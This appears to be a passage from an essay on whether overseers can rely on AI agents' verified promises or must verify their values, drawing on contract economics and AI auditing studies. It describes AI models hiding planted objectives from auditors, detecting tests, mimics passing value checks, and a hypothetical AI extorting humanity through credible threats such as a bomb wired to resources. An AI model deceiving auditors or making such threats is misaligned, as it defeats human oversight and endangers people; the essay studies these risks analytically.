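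The examples fit both readings equally well, so choosing the superficial one isn't a logical error. The choice shows which reading these models tended to favor when the evidence didn't settle the question, as evidence about values often doesn't. The test doesn't measure what the models themselves value, and a far more capable arbitrator might favor the other reading.

The opposing view is that no giant arbitrator is needed, because scrutinising an advanced network may be easier than disguising its intentions. The worm is an imperfect comparison because the map of its nervous system shows which neurons connect but not how strongly, so nobody can use the map to simulate it. The inspector has every weight of the candidate's network, so it can run copies in thousands of invented situations, including ones where a betrayal would be safe and profitable, without understanding how the network works.

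This is an advantage, but the evidence so far suggests that disguising a network's values takes fairly little effort. AuditBench made its models harder to audit with one extra round of training not to confess, even though the auditor was a newer model than the ones it examined. Invented situations also work only if the candidate believes they are real, and several of the newest models often suspect a test. Still, the auditor in those experiments had a small budget, and nobody has yet tested a network against an inspector with thousands of times its computing power.

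If the arbitrator is a trained network, its builders will also have to find out what it values. They can watch every step of its training, which they couldn't do for one another. But Anthropic's experience with Claude suggests that this isn't enough to know how the network will behave in situations the training didn't cover.

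## Choosing between verified promises and verified values

Nobody can yet read a neural network's values from its weights, but an inspector can prove what a short program submitted by an AI agent will do. With limited time and computing power, the inspector has to decide how much to rely on a promise made this way and how much effort to put into finding out what the agent wants. The choice depends on what the agent could do after the deal and whether the inspector could stop it.

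### When a promise is enough

An inspector can rely on an agent's promise without knowing its values when the inspector can list the harmful acts and either prevent them or detect them in time to respond. The division of S meets both conditions because seizing the extra share is the only harmful act in the game, and the shared computer releases S only as the two programs specify.

A longer deal, such as a promise to supply S every year, is harder to cover. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) predicts that smart contracts, which are agreements that a program carries out automatically, will be more useful in the short term than norms that people explain to AI agents in words. But a smart contract needs a reliable digital source for the facts it depends on. It can release a payment when a sensor records a shipment of S, but it can't respond to an impurity that no sensor measures.

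Language models already run into the problem of gaps. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), two copies of the same model played a board game in which each tried to reach a goal square. A player paid a chip of the matching colour for every square it entered. One player started with red chips and the other with blue, so on some boards neither could finish without the other's help. Players could promise to pay for each other's later moves, but nothing enforced these promises, and on average 32 per cent went unfulfilled.

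Some pairs could also negotiate a binding contract before the game, either in code or in ordinary language. A code contract listed the squares that each player would pay for. With an ordinary-language contract, a separate AI judge read the negotiation before each move and decided whether the agreement covered that move. On the boards where each player needed the other, both players finished in 61 per cent of games without a contract, 79 per cent with a code contract and 46 per cent with an ordinary-language contract.

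The contracts covered an average of about 2.6 squares per game, but the players needed help with four, so they had to keep trading. Pairs with ordinary-language contracts proposed fewer than half as many further trades as pairs with code contracts, and they nearly always cited the existing contract when they refused a trade. An incomplete agreement can therefore be worse than none if the parties treat it as complete. The study used six models from 2025, mostly with one game per board. Wyse and colleagues warn that code contracts may work less well where nobody can foresee every outcome.

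### Who decides what the agreement leaves out

Economists call a contract complete if it specifies what each party will do in every possible situation. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that nobody can write one for an AI system, because real situations are too varied to list and human values are too hard to turn into a score.

In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), the economist Oliver Hart illustrates the consequences of this with a power station next to a coal mine. The two sign a contract that fixes the quantity, quality and price of coal for many years, but they can't foresee which impurities will matter. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the problem. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine and more expensive to burn, and the contract permits it. The mine can charge a high price for switching to cleaner coal, because the power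 station has no other mine nearby.

Hart and Sanford Grossman equated ownership with what they called the "residual control right," the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open. The mine's owner decides which coal to dig, so the owner's aims matter to the power station. Likewise, the candidate's values matter to the inspector to the extent that the candidate holds the residual control rights.

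Instead of reading a candidate's values, the inspector can keep ownership rights for itself. The power station can buy the mine, order low-ash coal and replace a manager who refuses. Humanity could insist on owning the plant where the paperclip AI makes S. Hart notes that this weakens the manager's incentive to improve the mine, because the new owner can take part of the gain. Ownership is also worth little if nobody else can run the mine, since the manager can then demand a huge raise for following orders. An inspector is likely to face this second problem if it depends on a candidate far more capable than itself.

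The inspector should worry more about gaps that could allow more damage. Governments' contracts with private prison companies cover food, hygiene, health care and education in detail but, according to Hart and his co-authors, leave important gaps concerning guards' use of force and the quality of staff. A company can therefore save money by hiring cheap, unqualified guards. Hart and his co-authors conclude that the case for private provision is weak for maximum-security prisons, where preventing violence matters most, but good for rubbish collection.

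The economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole objected that a contract could remove the need for ownership by making people reveal what a court can't see. Suppose the mine declares that clean coal costs it 14 a tonne, and the power station knows the true cost is 10. The power station can challenge the figure, in which case the mine pays a large fine and receives an offer to sell at 12. If the mine sells, it has shown that its cost was below 14, and the power station collects the fine. If it refuses, the power station also pays a fine. The mine therefore does best by telling the truth from the start.

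Hart knows of no real contract that works like this, and he concludes that people aren't fully rational. AIs might be rational enough to use such contracts, so their agreements might leave fewer gaps than human ones. But the method only works if the power station already knows the mine's true cost and just can't prove it. An inspector that doesn't know the candidate's values wouldn't know when to challenge.

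### Grants that the inspector can't take back

If the inspector can stop supplying the candidate at any time, the harm from a gap in the agreement is limited to what the candidate does before the inspector notices. But if the inspector hands over resources permanently, the candidate's values will guide every later use that the agreement doesn't restrict.

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, discusses ways to make such deals safer. The parties can agree for a limited period and then renegotiate, much as the signatories of the 1959 Antarctic Treaty provided for a review after 30 years. Society can cap the share of future resources that anyone may sign away, perhaps at 10 per cent. The parties can also agree to cancel the deal if a future AI model that they both accept judges it to have been badly conceived. But if they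 plan to renegotiate, each side may race to be the stronger one when the period ends, because the stronger side will get better terms.

Waiting until someone can verify values also risks losing a deal that would benefit both sides. In Forethought's example, two great powers each have an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units of resources or with 1. If each tenfold increase in resources is worth the same to them, that gamble is worth only as much as a guaranteed 100 units, so both would do better to agree now on 5,000 each. Once it becomes clear who will win, the winner has no reason to share.

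The inspector may also care what the candidate does with its own share. Robin Hanson, who argues that shared law matters more than shared values, acknowledges on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that people can have "meddling preferences" about how others live. Sometimes a promise can satisfy these too. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* suggests that a minority that cared about the welfare of digital minds could offer the majority something in return for treating those minds better. If the paperclip AI planned to run its factories with digital workers that suffer, humanity could offer it S to use workers that don't. But humanity has to know what to ask for, so no promise can make the candidate use its share in good ways that nobody has thought of. A candidate with humane values might do so unprompted.

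### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that an inspector examines 1,000 candidates, of which 100 are mimics. It wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the 900 sincere candidates, so 810 pass. It can use a strong test of values that catches 90 per cent of mimics or a weak one that catches 20 per cent. Each mimic it admits does 100 units of harm, less whatever a binding promise prevents.

| | Strong test | Weak test |
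|---|---|---|
| Sincere candidates admitted | 810 | 810 |
| Mimics admitted | 10 | 80 |
| Mimics as a share of those admitted | 1.2% | 9.0% |
| Expected loss per admitted candidate, no promise | 1.22 | 8.99 |
| Expected loss with a promise covering 90% of the harm | 0.12 | 0.90 |

The weak test with the promise leaves a smaller loss than the strong test alone, 0.90 against 1.22. Using the strong test and the promise together is better still, so the inspector has to choose between them only if it can't use both.

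If the promise covers too little, the inspector would do better with the strong test alone. With coverage c, the weak test leaves a loss of 8.99 × (1 − c), which equals the strong test's loss of 1.22 when c is about 86 per cent and rises to 1.80 when c is 80 per cent.

These results assume that the promise always prevents the harm it covers. If enforcement works only 95 per cent of the time, a promise covering 90 per cent of the harm prevents 85.5 per cent, and the loss rises to 1.30. The example also assumes that a mimic does no more harm through the gaps when the promise blocks its other options. That assumption seems unlikely to hold, because a mimic can read the agreement. If it did 20 units of harm through the gaps instead of 10, the loss would double to 1.80.

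The calculation treats all mimics as equally harmful and sincere candidates as harmless, and it leaves out any loss from turning away 90 sincere ones. It also assumes that the inspector knows how many candidates are mimics and how many mimics each test catches. If half the candidates were mimics, the strong test alone would leave a loss of 10 and the weak test with the promise would leave 4.7, but the strong test would be better if coverage fell below about 79 per cent. The weak test's detection rate is close to the average that auditors achieved on the hardest models in AuditBench, while the strong test's rate is hypothetical.

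### Whether commitments suffice

Some writers think verifying values is unnecessary. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes governing AI agents through legally enforceable contracts, which would remove any dependence on an agent's benevolence or preferences. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that humans and AIs will by default be in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each side's dominant strategy is to destroy or permanently disempower the other. They propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. The two sides could then make many small trades that benefit both, and would have more to lose from conflict.

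The argument works if the trades are likely to continue. Suppose the inspector and the candidate play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, and any betrayal ends cooperation for good. A candidate that betrays the inspector gets 3 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 2 in every round. It does better by cooperating if the chance of another round is always above one half.

Leskelä points out that this chance may fall as the stakes grow, because an agent may become able to wipe out its rivals, leaving nobody to punish it. Most agents would be honest while the stakes were low, whatever they planned to do later, so a long record of small, honest trades is weak evidence of how an agent will act once betrayal is safe.

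Hanson's answer relies on institutions. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, another essay on his blog, he argues that modern peace depends on people's ability to make commitments and monitor key acts, and very little on how similar they are. He recommends that robots keep peace among themselves through the same institutions they use with humans, so that a robot that robbed humans would weaken the rules that protect it from other robots. He adds that similar values can even cause conflict, since people who all want a sea view bid against one another. An AI with billions of patients of its own would compete with S more than many AIs with stranger goals would.

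Hanson's proposal is persuasive for a world with many AIs of similar power, but it gives little protection against a single dominant AI, which has no other AIs to fear. One commenter on his earlier essay raised this danger and asked what would happen if the robots wanted to turn everything into paperclips.

The argument for values in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) doesn't depend on anyone's power. The paper suggests that AI agents could make commitments based on their values, because values indicate what an agent will do in a wide variety of situations. Such a commitment could cover cases that a list of rules leaves out. But the paper leaves open how to stop agents from falsely claiming to have principles, which is the problem the inspector started with.

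Other writers expect capable AIs to solve that problem, for instance by letting others inspect copies of them, disclosing secrets on agreed conditions or building a joint successor. Clifton sees these methods as grounds for optimism but says they could come too late, because AIs might be able to start destructive conflicts before they can examine each other's inner workings, and an AI racing against rivals might put off making itself readable.

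Pessimists add that deception may improve as fast as inspection. Forethought describes AI systems that would punish their own owner for breaking a deal, which would make the owner's promise credible. But the other side would have to verify that the punishing system works as described. Nobody knows whether inspectors or deceivers will have the advantage among very capable AIs. For today's models, the evidence suggests that deceivers have the advantage, since auditors often miss even objectives that researchers planted.

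### How commitment strengthens threats

A technology that makes promises credible can also make threats credible. Suppose the paperclip AI demands enough S to save half a billion people, and threatens otherwise to destroy enough S to save two billion. It would lose a quarter of a paperclip by carrying out the threat and gain nothing, so without a commitment humanity can expect it to back down. If the AI visibly commits itself to the threat, humanity has to choose between losing half a billion lives and losing two billion.

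The AI gains half a paperclip when humanity gives in to its threat and loses a quarter of one when humanity refuses, so the threat benefits the AI on average if humanity gives in more than a third of the time. If humanity gives in half the time, it loses 1.25 billion lives on average. Clifton warns that a modest increase in credibility could therefore make conflict worse overall by encouraging more threats.

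Commitments can also clash. If each side binds itself to accept no less than 60 per cent of what they are dividing before learning what the other has done, they will fight even though both are honest. Clifton suggests that agents could agree on fallback procedures for when their commitments conflict. Agreements can also harm outsiders. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* gives the example of humans who are left out of deals between AIs because they are less able to use the new technology.

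Forethought worries that threats could destroy much of the value that trade creates, especially if producing suffering takes fewer resources than producing anything that would make up for it. For example, someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat large numbers of them to extort money from someone who does. Forethought thinks the sides might not all agree to a legal system that reliably prevented this.

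Leskelä is more hopeful, because verifying a complex commitment often takes work from both sides. A kidnapper can't hire a lawyer to write an enforceable contract to kill the hostages, and the target of a threat can refuse to help verify it. Agents that built a joint arbitrator could also forbid it from certifying extortion. She sees simple automatic devices as the main exception. They suit destructive threats because the target can understand them without cooperating. For example, the paperclip AI could wire a bomb to a store of S and let humanity look at it.
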